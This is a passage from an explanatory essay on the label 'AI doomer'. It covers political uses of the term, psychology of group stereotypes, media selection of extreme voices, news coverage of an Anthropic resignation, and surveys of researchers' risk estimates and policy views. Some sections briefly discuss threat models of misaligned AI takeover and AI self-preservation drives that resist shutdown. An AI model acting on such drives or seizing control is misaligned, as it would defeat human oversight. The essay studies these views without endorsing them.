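Later writers gave the word other meanings. An essay published by the Social Science Research Council contrasts optimists, who believe that superhuman AI will bring a utopia, with doomers, who believe that the outcomes "will be deleterious". This definition does imply confidence, but the outcome need not be extinction. *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (Wong, 2025), an article in The Atlantic, was more sympathetic to doomers. Its subtitle called them "the industry's apocalyptic voices" and said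 they were becoming harder to dismiss.

### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

By 2025 the word had become part of American politics. That November David Sacks, then President Trump's AI and crypto czar, claimed that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had spent $1 billion turning Americans against AI. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) describes the research Sacks relied on, by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture. She had mapped hundreds of organisations that favour strict regulation of advanced AI or even a moratorium, and traced much of their money to a few donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. Open Philanthropy was by far the largest of these donors.

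Sacks counted organisations as part of the complex based on their support for regulation and their source of funding, not on any probability of extinction. Open Philanthropy replied that AI could accelerate science and economic growth but also posed "some unprecedented risks", and that it wanted to help manage the risks and realise the benefits. A group could hold that view with a p(doom) of 3%. Open Philanthropy also funded safety research at OpenAI and Anthropic, which would make little sense for a funder that thought those companies' success meant certain death.

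Sacks cited a poll as evidence of the campaign's effect. In it, 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in many ways besides how much effective altruists spend in them. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people feared cheating, bias and job loss, not the dangers that worried the billionaires. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists working on AI safety, later found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among possible concerns about AI, which supports his view. Money may well have helped concerned researchers reach politicians and universities, but it doesn't explain well why the public dislikes AI, because that dislike is mostly about other concerns.

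In January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported Sacks's warning that pessimism could make America lose the AI race. Fortune defined the "AI doomer mindset" as the view that *unconstrained* AI will eventually be a net negative for humanity. This is one of the loosest published definitions. It includes someone who expects AI to do great good under sensible rules and some net harm without them, even though that person may never have thought about extinction.

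The word then spread to election campaigns. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, super PACs, which can raise unlimited sums to influence elections, have called the AI safety community "doomers" and accused it of impeding American progress. The super PACs' backers include Meta, OpenAI and tech figures allied with Trump. The super PACs also say that the regulation this community wants would favour Anthropic, which received early investment from some of the AI safety movement's main donors. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the company's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, blamed incendiary rhetoric from "doomers". Lehane was referring to the warnings' tone, and a Substack account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. But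 Altman had signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, so he may also be a doomer by the definition Prospect used.

The same report, from April 2026, is about AI safety groups that recruit online video makers to spread their warnings. The phrase "doomer influencers" appears in its web address, though its text uses "doomers" only when reporting what critics say. The phrase poorly describes some of the people in the report. One eight-week fellowship required participants to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society, which included workplace automation as well as catastrophe. Hank Green, a YouTube star who made a paid post with the campaign group ControlAI, said that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". By then, a critic could apply the word "doomer" to someone who had helped to publicise the argument without believing it.

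### Doom trolling

In 2026 Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, coined the related term "doom trolling" in the New York Times to criticise how AI companies talk about their own products. Moneywise's *What’s ‘doom trolling’ and why are AI leaders leaning so heavily into* quotes him as saying that the companies "solemnly describe the harms that their models will cause" while acting as if they could not prevent them. According to the article, he thinks these companies see a "nontrivial chance" of their systems wreaking havoc on society and perhaps ending civilisation. He is accusing them of building something they consider dangerous, which would be a serious charge even if they thought the chance of disaster was 5%.

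Newport's complaint therefore isn't aimed at concerned researchers as such, and many of them would agree with it. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that there was a real risk of AI safety people being "too cozy with AI companies". Others quoted by Moneywise go further than Newport by suggesting that the companies use fear to attract investors, or to get rules that only large firms can follow. Those motives may be real, but they can't explain warnings from academics with nothing to sell. Readers could easily take "doom trolling" and "doomer" for the same accusation.

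### Who accepts the name, and what else to call them

A few people whom critics call doomers have adopted the word. Liron Shapira made it part of the brand of *Doom Debates*, an online programme on which he argues with guests about human extinction from AI. Others use it on Twitter because it is short, or in reply to someone who used it as an insult. But most don't call themselves doomers, and the anthropologist Spencer Kaplan never heard anyone in AI safety do so.

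The fullest case against the word is the post on reasons not to say "doomer", published on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. Its writer worried mainly that the label turns a belief into an identity. Someone who says "Given the evidence I have seen, I think AI will probably go badly" can revise that view next month. Being a doomer sounds more permanent, and it invites people to defend their side. The writer also argued that people should be wary of giving others a name they did not choose and that many use to mock them. Groups sometimes reclaim such names, but the writer thought a reclaimed name would still turn a belief into an identity.

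The word was also ambiguous. The writer had assumed it meant someone with a p(doom) above about 80%, but people in a quick poll at a party gave several other definitions.

One commenter replied that anyone who criticises the word has to supply a better one. The commenter complained that people had been content with "AI safety community" until Yudkowsky decided that the phrase now covered less serious work and promoted "AI notkilleveryoneism" instead. Few others adopted the new term. The commenter argued that the public was bound to call these people something, since they were spending tens of millions of dollars a year on a major political programme. The commenter felt forced to choose between being inaccurate and being rude, and chose to be rude.

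This complaint about the lack of a short name is fair, and it explains why people who aren't hostile still use "doomer". It depends, however, on the assumption that the word, though rude, is accurate. That may be true for Yudkowsky and his closest colleagues, but the word is inaccurate for someone who puts the risk at 10%.

The substitutes that people have suggested all have drawbacks of their own.

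| Proposed name | Drawback |
|---|---|
| AI pessimist | Also fits critics such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, who think AI is harmful but reject the extinction argument |
| AI concerned | Could equally describe someone worried about jobs or privacy |
| MIRI-style pessimist | Works for one school of thought and leaves out people such as Hinton |
| AI prepper | Suggests getting ready to live through a disaster, when most of these people want to prevent it |
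| Someone who puts doom above 80% | Precise, but too long for a headline |

Rob Bensinger's four terms tied to numerical bands are precise and fairly short, but readers have to learn them first. The post's writer preferred to spell out the belief and thought the extra words might even help by making it slightly harder to talk about people instead of arguments. Another commenter doubted that new vocabulary would make much difference, because people on social media would divide into tribes whatever they called one another.

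Labels for the other side have the same problem. "AI optimist" could mean someone who expects AI to go well, someone who is confident that a treaty will stop superintelligence, or someone who would be glad to see AI replace humanity. One person in these discussions preferred "AI risk skeptic", which at least identifies what is in dispute. People have also used "AI risk denier", which at least one critic of the AI risk argument disliked about as much as concerned researchers dislike "doomer".

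## Why the most extreme voices come to represent a group

Most concerned researchers who have given an estimate are far from certain of doom, but people often treat the few who think catastrophe is nearly certain as representative of the rest. Psychologists and political scientists have studied similar misperceptions of political parties, professions and nationalities. Their participants judged students, nurses and American voters, not AI researchers, so using their results to explain the "AI doomer" image is an inference. The evidence about the media's part is more direct, because anyone can compare an article with the statement it reports.

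### Seeing other groups as uniform

In 1980 the psychologists George Quattrone and Edward Jones published an experiment with students at Princeton and Rutgers. Participants watched a student make a choice, such as whether to wait alone or with other people. Some believed he went to their own university, and others believed he went to the other one. They then estimated how many students at his university would have made the same choice. Participants generalised more from a student at the other university, especially when they had no strong expectations about what students there would choose.

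Psychologists call the tendency to see members of other groups as more alike than members of one's own the **outgroup homogeneity effect**. Guinote et al. (2002) describe the finding as "consistent, although not universal". The effect is also small on average. When people rate groups on a scale, they place other groups slightly towards "all alike" and their own slightly towards "all different".

Sometimes the effect reverses, and people see their own group as the more uniform one. *Asymmetries in Judgements of Ingroup and Outgroup Variability* (Devos, Comby and Deschamps, 1996) reviews a field of more than 40 studies, some of which found this reversal. It is particularly likely among members of small minorities and people who identify strongly with their group. Concerned researchers are a small minority. If the pattern holds for them, some of the overgeneralising will come from members of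 the group who say "we believe" on behalf of colleagues who are less sure.

According to Devos and colleagues, researchers most often explain the outgroup effect by familiarity. People meet members of their own group more often and in more situations, so they see more of its variety. This bias could arise without faulty reasoning, because small samples usually understate how much a group varies. A researcher who has argued about AI with fifty colleagues has probably met both someone whose estimate is 5% and someone whose estimate is 80%, while a person who has heard only one concerned researcher speak has seen no disagreement among them. Other explanations involve motives, such as wanting another group to be predictable or wanting to justify discriminating against it.

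Outsiders can also be right that a group is uniform. Guinote et al. had high-power and low-power groups interact, then asked observers to rate them. Some observers did not know which group had the power. The results suggest that members of the powerful groups actually differed more from one another than members of the less powerful groups did. Showing that a perception is biased therefore requires comparing it with the group itself. The February 2026 summit survey allows that comparison for researchers worried about AI risk, and their answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

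The outgroup effect can explain why outsiders take one speaker as typical, but not why that speaker is extreme. If the first concerned researcher they heard of had been Joseph Carlsmith, who originally put the risk at 5%, the same effect would have led them to think the whole group was only mildly worried.

### Judging a group by its distinctive members

*The Parties in our Heads* (Ahler and Sood, 2017) tested how well Americans know who supports the two main parties. In a March 2015 YouGov survey, 1,000 people estimated what percentage of each party's supporters belonged to each of four groups that people associate with that party. The results for half of these groups were as follows.

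| Group | Average guess | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans who earn over $250,000 a year | 38.2% | 2.2% |
| Democrats who are gay, lesbian or bisexual | 31.7% | 6.3% |
| Democrats who belong to a union | 39.3% | 10.5% |
| Republicans who are evangelical Christians | 41.6% | 34.3% |

The guesses for the eight groups exceeded the true shares by 342% on average. People were worse at judging the opposing party, but they also overestimated the share of stereotypical groups in their own.

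Ahler and Sood explain this with a formula from the economist Pedro Bordalo and colleagues. A trait becomes part of a group's stereotype when it has a high **likelihood ratio**, which is the share of the group that has the trait divided by the share of everyone else who has it. Even a rare trait can have a high ratio. Very few Republicans earn over $250,000, but if an even smaller share of other people do, high earnings help to distinguish Republicans. People then picture a rich Republican and forget how few Republicans are rich.

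Near-certainty about catastrophe could work in the same way. As an invented example, suppose that 10% of concerned researchers and 0.5% of other people think catastrophe is at least 90% likely. The likelihood ratio is 20, although 90% of concerned researchers don't hold this view. Suppose also that 75% of concerned researchers and 95% of other people think humanity will probably survive. That ratio is about 0.8, so this belief does little to distinguish concerned researchers from other people, even though most of them hold it. Someone asked to picture a concerned researcher would be more likely to think of the rare belief than the common one.

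Vivid cases are also easier to remember. In an experiment that the psychologist Myron Rothbart and colleagues published in 1978, participants read about a series of people, a fixed share of whom had committed crimes. Participants gave higher estimates of the number of criminals when the crimes were serious. Someone who reads ten interviews about AI may likewise remember the speaker who expected everyone to die and forget the one who wanted better testing.

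Ahler and Sood tested several other explanations for their results. People might exaggerate to express dislike of a party, so they offered some participants five cents for every answer within five percentage points of the truth. People might be bad with percentages, so they asked others to give figures that added up to 100. They told a third set how common each group was in the whole population. None of these changes made answers much more accurate, so people seem to have believed what they reported.

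For seven of the eight groups, the respondents who followed political news most closely had the most distorted beliefs. News coverage may be a cause, since most people learn about parties from the media and not from meeting a representative sample of supporters, but Ahler and Sood acknowledge that a correlation can't establish this. If AI coverage has a similar effect, the people who have read the most about concerned researchers could be the most convinced that those researchers are sure of doom.

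Correct information had a modest effect. In an experiment with 1,036 people, Ahler and Sood told some participants the true shares for the opposing party. Partisans who received this information were 6.6 percentage points less likely to place the party's typical supporter at the most extreme position on issues such as tax and abortion. Asking people to estimate the shares without correcting them had about half that effect, which was too small to rule out chance.

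The participants in these studies judged who belonged to a party, while the "AI doomer" image is about what people believe. A direct test would ask members of the public what share of AI safety researchers put the risk at 90% or more, then compare their guesses with a survey of those researchers. Half the participants could see the real distribution of estimates first. If the party results carry over, that half would describe the typical researcher as somewhat less extreme, but many of them would still hold the "doomer" image.

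### The weak man

The philosophers Scott Aikin and John Casey distinguish two easier targets that people attack in place of the view an opponent offers. A **straw man** is a distorted version of someone's view. A **weak man** is a view that someone in the group really holds, presented as though it were the group's typical or best view.

Claiming that concerned researchers are certain of doom is a weak man, because it generalises from people who do hold extreme views to people who think something quite different. Roman Yampolskiy has put the probability at 99.99%, and Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that everyone would die if development continued. Claiming that concerned researchers expect today's chatbots to kill everyone would be a straw man, since even the most alarmed of them are worried about systems that don't exist yet.

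A weak man, meaning a real but extreme view presented as typical of a group, is harder to correct than a straw man. People whose views have been misrepresented can point to what they actually said, but this doesn't work against someone who quotes Yampolskiy accurately. The only effective reply is to show how many people in the group agree with him, which requires a survey and a more patient audience.

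Critics can argue against the near-certain position without committing the weak man fallacy. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote a book for the general public, and a reviewer who argues against it is answering its actual claims. The reviewer commits the fallacy only by concluding that concern about AI risk in general has been refuted. Marc Andreessen took that further step when he used Yudkowsky's passage on airstrikes to describe what supporters of regulation wanted. Concerned researchers can make the same mistake about their critics by treating the most careless dismissal they find online as the case against them.

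The word "weak" can also be misleading. The view that doom is nearly certain might turn out to be correct, and its defenders have published longer arguments than many people with lower estimates. Presenting that view as typical still misrepresents the group, even if the view is well supported.

### Who gets heard

Most people know concerned researchers only through the media, so editors and event organisers shape the group's image by choosing who speaks. Editors need claims that fit in a headline, which favours "AI will kill us all" over a 10–90% estimate that assumes superintelligence gets built. Debate organisers need two clear sides. At the Munk Debate in Toronto in June 2023, Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that AI research and development posed an existential threat, while Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that it did not. The next month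 Bengio put the chance of catastrophe at about 20%, but an audience that knew only which side he took couldn't have distinguished him from someone whose estimate was 99%.

Even an organiser who chose speakers at random would often include someone with a very high estimate. About 15% of respondents in the summit survey put the risk at 70% or more. If 15% of a large group hold that view, the chance that none of ten randomly chosen speakers holds it is 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%, so the chance that at least one does is about 80%.

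| Speakers chosen at random | At least one at 70% or more | Most of them at 70% or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15% |
| 3 | 39% | 6% |
| 5 | 56% | 3% |
| 10 | 80% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 96% | below 0.01% |

A journalist who interviews ten people and leads with the most alarming will therefore feature this view about four times in five. One who reports what most of the ten think will almost never present it as the group's opinion, though both journalists quote people accurately. Interviewing more people makes the second journalist's story more representative but has the opposite effect on the first's.

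An estimate of 70% is not near-certainty, and perhaps only one of the 59 summit respondents answered 90% or more. If so, a group of ten speakers chosen at random from the 59 would include that person about one time in six.

People also choose whether to speak publicly. A person who expects everyone to die has a simple message and a strong reason to deliver it, whereas someone who puts the risk at 15% may feel they have little to add or spend most of an interview on qualifications. In August 2026, according to Axios, Geoffrey Hinton gave CNN his usual 10–20% but added that anyone who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess". Neel Nanda once declined to give a number. Suppose the 15% of people with high estimates are three times as likely as everyone else to accept an invitation. They would then make up 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.85), or about 35%, of those who accept, and a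 group of ten speakers would include at least one of them 99% of the time. The factor of three is invented, but the example shows how much a moderate difference in willingness can change who appears.

Some pressures also make pessimistic views less visible. Yudkowsky dislikes giving probabilities, so the best-known pessimist is missing from many tables of them. Employees with stock in an AI company may have reasons to keep quiet. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic made headlines in September 2026, claims that insiders soften what they say to the press. It isn't obvious how much these pressures offset the eagerness of confident speakers.

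Social media can also make extreme voices more prominent, because a few people write most of the posts. In 2019 the Pew Research Center found that the most active 10% of adult American Twitter users produced about 80% of that group's tweets. A 2024 review by Claire Robertson and colleagues reported that the 3% of active social media accounts that were toxic produced a third of all content. Neither result is about AI, and people who post often or rudely don't necessarily hold extreme opinions. But if the 15% of concerned researchers with the highest estimates posted ten times as often as the rest, they would write 64% of the group's posts. Testing whether anything like this happens would require matching researchers' accounts with their estimates.

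### What Coxon and Hubinger wrote

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quotes his claim that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is over.

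Anthropic's Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and added, "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He estimated the chance at ">10% within the next decade" and wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that AI developers believed their technology could cause extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", possibly within a few years.

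None of them wrote that extinction was certain, or even likely. Hubinger expressed a firm belief that AI *could* kill everyone. Someone can believe that and still think it probably won't happen, just as someone can be sure that a house could burn down this year without expecting it to. A hurried reader may miss the "could" and take "earnestly believe" to mean that Hubinger expects AI to kill everyone.

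Coxon gave no probability in that sentence, and he was reporting other people's belief. He also raised the possibility of a temporary ban on making models more capable. On CNN he said, "Right now there's no risk of extinction," according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. He sounded more urgent in other interviews, telling the Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027 and WIRED that his former colleagues called the next year or two "crunch time for humanity".

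All three men wrote as if they spoke for a whole group. Coxon referred to "the people building AI", Hubinger to "we" and Marks to "AI developers". Yet Coxon complained in the same thread that many at OpenAI had "not deeply internalised the civilisational stakes", according to NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'*. If he is right, many of the people building AI don't earnestly believe what he attributed to them. These posts fit the finding that members of a small minority can overestimate how much they agree, though three posts can't show that this is the reason. The men may have been describing the colleagues they knew.

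### How the story spread

Coxon's post had more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares it with posts about two earlier resignations. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 had 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, warning that the world was "in peril", and his announcement had about a million views in its first two days.

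Audiences do not always favour the most alarming speaker. Yudkowsky and Yampolskiy were making more extreme claims years earlier without causing this uproar. Coxon and Hubinger were newsworthy partly because of where they had worked. Coxon also had less reason than most to advertise Anthropic. He told Axios that he had been there for only four months and left before any of his stock vested. An editor may choose an insider who sounds more moderate over a more extreme outsider.

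Lichtenberg adds two possible explanations. Public opinion had turned against data centres earlier in the year, so the warning reached people who already distrusted the industry. The warning may also have set off an **availability cascade**, Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a process in which hearing a claim repeatedly makes it seem more plausible, so more people repeat it. A cascade can amplify a true claim as easily as a false one, so the number of views is not evidence for or against Coxon's warning, nor does it show how many researchers agree with him. Lichtenberg doesn't test either explanation, but the figures show that much the same message can reach 100 times as many people on one occasion as on another.

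### What the coverage kept and lost

Twelve news articles on the episode, from ten outlets, conveyed the uncertainty better than the stereotype of alarmist journalism would suggest. None of their headlines changed "could" to "will". Fox Business put "over 10% chance" and the correct time frame in its headline, and included Hubinger's statement that the risk from present models was low. Open Magazine used the dramatic headline *‘AI could kill us all’*, but its summary referred to "some experts" who feared a "double-digit risk" that AI could cause extinction within a decade. That is close to what Hubinger wrote, and "some experts" is more cautious than his "we". These articles are not a random sample, so worse ones may well exist.

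Small changes were more common. The L.A. Times asked about a "10% chance" in its headline, which turned Hubinger's lower limit into his estimate, though the article had it right. Axios went further in a follow-up, describing the researchers as acknowledging a "non-zero chance" of extinction. That phrase could also describe a one-in-a-million chance, so it greatly understated Hubinger's concern.

Several outlets confused whose belief they were reporting. Coxon had written about what AI builders believed, but the headlines of NDTV and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic researcher quits over ‘out of control’ AI fears* quoted "AI could kill us all" as his own claim. He very likely agrees with it, so this does him little harm. Hindustan Times then wrote that the people building these systems were "aware" that AI could end humanity within years, which presents a disputed belief as fact. It also said he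 claimed that Anthropic wanted to be first to build an "uncontrollable" system. In the passage it quoted, he had said only that the company was racing to get there first because it trusted nobody else to act responsibly. International Business Times kept the attribution, with a headline saying that AI builders feared the technology could kill everyone by 2030.

The first Axios report opened with a warning that AI could destroy humans "this decade". That fits Coxon's deadline but not Hubinger's, which is about 2036. Axios quoted both men a few lines later, so a careful reader could see the difference. The report also told readers that nobody was calling AI an imminent threat.

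### Whom reporters quoted alongside them

An article can also give readers the wrong idea even when all its quotations are accurate. Scripps News published a CNN story that began with a claim, attributed to people in the AI industry, that the technology "could" wipe out humanity. Its second paragraph gave Hubinger's estimate of greater than 10%. The next two paragraphs quoted Soares, who called the death of everyone on the planet the most likely outcome, and the article never returned to Hubinger.

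The rest of the story set Soares and Thomas Larsen, a former employee of Soares's institute, against three sceptics. Larsen said an AI could conceivably trick a person into building a deadly virus. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objected that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, and Herbert Lin of Stanford University said that few AI people know much about nuclear weapons. The article called the two sides "AI doomsayers and skeptics". Nobody in it argued that extinction was unlikely but far too probable to ignore, which is roughly the view of someone who puts the chance at 10% or 20%. The article introduced the subject with Hubinger's number, but the person it used to explain the worry was a man who thinks extinction is the most likely outcome.

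CNN's story was about how AI could physically kill eight billion people, a question Soares has spent years answering. A reporter who wants a detailed account of extinction will naturally go to someone who expects it. Soares was a reasonable choice to explain the mechanism, but the choice misleads readers about how confident the typical concerned researcher is.

Another Axios article instead compared Hubinger with people with similar estimates. It cited Hinton (10–20%), Elon Musk (up to 20%) and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". It explained that people inside a lab may use a 10% p(doom) as shorthand for great uncertainty about a new technology, while other people hear it as they would hear an aircraft maker admit to a one-in-ten chance that its next generation of planes will end in disaster. It also kept the condition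 in Paul Christiano's expectation that humanity would permanently lose control of superintelligence built "without more robust alignment".

The Axios follow-up that mentioned a "non-zero chance" also included the extremes. Its list of estimates began with Yampolskiy's 99.99%, followed by LeCun's view that doom was much less likely than a nuclear holocaust, and then the figures from Musk, Amodei and Hinton. Readers had to go past the first entry to see that near-certainty of doom was unusual.

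Articles can also leave out a person's near-certainty. The L.A. Times described Yudkowsky as having adopted the view that AI "could lead to human extinction", which is accurate but far milder than what he has written. Readers of that article would have learned that Yudkowsky and Hubinger both thought extinction possible, but not how differently they rate its probability.

An experiment could measure how much it matters who is quoted alongside Hubinger. Researchers could give one group of readers the CNN story as published and give another group a version that replaces Soares's quotations with those of someone who puts the probability of doom at 15%. They would then ask both groups what probability Hubinger gave and what most AI safety researchers believe. If the first group gave higher answers, the difference would come from who was quoted, since every quotation in both versions would be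 accurate.

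## Disagreements that the label hides

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the chance of AI going very badly at 25%, and his company trains some of the most advanced models in the world. Geoffrey Hinton's estimate is lower, at 10–20%, yet he signed the October 2025 call for a ban on developing superintelligence. The label "AI doomer" can cover both men, and their estimates don't explain why they want different things. Concerned researchers also disagree about which catastrophe is most likely, whether anyone could stop it, and which precautions are worth taking.

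### Which catastrophe they fear

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares mainly fear a takeover by misaligned AI. Other concerned researchers worry at least as much that a government or a few company executives could use advanced AI to seize power and keep it permanently. Rulers have always depended on soldiers and officials who might refuse an order, and AI could replace them. In this scenario the AI does what its owners want, so research that makes AI more obedient could make a takeover by people easier, even though it would help prevent a takeover by AI.

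Humans could also lose control gradually, without anyone seizing it. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call dangers of this kind systemic, because no single AI system has to behave badly. People might come to rely on AI for thinking they used to do themselves, or lose their bargaining power once machines do most of the work. They count a permanent totalitarian regime as an existential catastrophe, along with extinction. They also expect most real dangers to have several causes. For example, competition could lead a company to release a misaligned system that it would otherwise have tested for longer.

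The leaders of the field who answered the February 2026 summit survey gave a median risk estimate of 25%. They also rated whether people working on existential risks should put more or fewer resources into each danger, on a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). Takeover by humans using AI had the strongest support, with a mean of +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more work on it. Respondents leaned slightly against putting more resources into takeover by misaligned AI, the danger that most people associate with "doomers", with a mean of −0.14.

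Respondents who didn't favour more spending on misaligned AI may still consider it the greatest threat. The question was about changes to current spending, and someone can think the largest problem already gets enough. Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards less.

One critic suspected that some respondents had voted for more of everything while others had assumed a fixed budget. The critic added that the summit's reading list included memos by prominent people who wanted more work on human takeover. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos, though the organiser did not have full data on this.

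Respondents also favoured more work on "better futures" (+0.51), which aims to make the long-run future go well, not just to avoid disaster, and would seem pointless to someone certain of doom.

Fifty-eight respondents chose up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources. They most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States. Technical AI safety research ranked tenth of 14, chosen by 15%. In their memos, attendees disagreed about how well the technical work was going. Some thought alignment might be solvable and that developers had dealt with many of the worrying signs in recent models. Others thought today's models were misaligned in ways that would threaten humanity's survival in more capable systems. Attendees also disagreed about whether having AI do the alignment research was a real strategy or just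 a hope.

A wider survey would probably have found more disagreement. The commenter who listed five groups outside the summit's main circle thought that people around Anthropic were more positive about racing to build advanced AI than the typical guest, though they might not share a coherent worldview. Pause campaigners and people close to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also on the list, oppose such a race. People who study how AI systems and institutions interact worry about failures that no single well-behaved system would prevent, but the commenter admitted this group was not well defined. The commenter cared more about whether the organisers had invited each group's strongest critics of the consensus, such as Yudkowsky, than about how many members of each group attended.

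### Why experts disagree

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts about the beliefs behind their attitudes to risk. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and about 10% responded. Two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety. He asked how well they knew eight technical concepts and how far they agreed with nine statements, which he based on objections that AI experts had raised in earlier interviews. He didn't report any probabilities of doom.

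Field found two clusters of beliefs. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn them off, and that others overstated the catastrophic risks. They also tended to want AGI sooner. People who saw AI as an "uncontrollable agent" tended to expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and to think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

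The table gives average agreement with five of the statements, where 1 means "strongly disagree" and 5 means "strongly agree".

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
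| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

The three groups differ little over whether advanced AI will try to preserve itself, but far more over whether people could switch it off anyway and whether today's methods lead to AGI at all. However, the safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one-seventh, so they probably come from only seven people. Most of the seven came from one fellowship in Cambridge, where Field also did this research.

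Many respondents fit neither side of the public argument. In the whole sample, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. Those shares add up to 120%, so if the same people answered both questions, at least 20% agreed with both.

Many of the experts did not know the main ideas in AI safety. One is **instrumental convergence**, the tendency of systems with almost any goal to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. About 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name, while 21% knew it at least fairly well. (Field's abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it at all.) Another is **scalable oversight**, or methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than their supervisors. Only 15% of those familiar with it agreed that we can always turn AI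 off, compared with 41% of the rest.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing this research, but his evidence is weak. Knowing about instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with thinking the risks overstated, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation. Causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to learn the vocabulary. Field also had participants read a short text, in some cases a summary of the alignment problem by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher. Their opinions barely changed, and the small changes could have been due to chance. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, but the result gives no sign that explaining the concepts would end the disagreement. Yann LeCun has argued against these ideas in public for years and still rejects them.

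### What they want done

The most drastic proposal before the US Congress is a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that it would permanently ban superintelligence, including any system able to plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. It would also pause work on the most advanced AI until a new federal department wrote safety rules. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the bill was still in committee in November 2026. Sanders plans to revive it when the new Congress meets in January.

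Not everyone who supports the bill's ban expects disaster. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who endorsed it, said, speaking only for himself, that an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome on the current path. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI who also endorsed it, said that superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong".

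Sanders argued for a permanent ban while accepting that AI might turn out well. In a Senate speech on 2 December, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*, he said that AI might "proceed safely for the betterment of humanity" even without safeguards from Congress, but that he would rather be safe than sorry. To support the ban, he cited Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance of extinction, which implies at least an 80% chance of survival.

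Amodei's 25% is higher, but he opposes a general halt. In an essay on 30 November, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He argued that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that it can be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

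He does want the industry to slow down. Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and he said it would extend the delay if safety work had not progressed enough by then. He also wants laws that require independent testing and place outside evaluators inside AI companies. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes checkpoints that he favours. Once a model reached a defined level of capability, its developer would need evidence of specific safety properties before taking it further. If nobody could produce that evidence, the checkpoints could hold a model back for as long as a pause would.

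A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman instead suggested flexible limits on how much smarter than humans AI may become, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* contrasts Sanders's permanent ban with limits that rise as safety techniques improve.

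Critics doubt that Amodei's policy matches his concern. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic went public in November, so Amodei, its chief executive, has a strong financial interest in policies that let it keep building. Anthropic hopes that rivals will copy its good practices. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who put his p(doom) at 70% in 2025, objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that its standards are "still woefully inadequate" and thinks that by competing for the lead it pushes its rivals to go faster.

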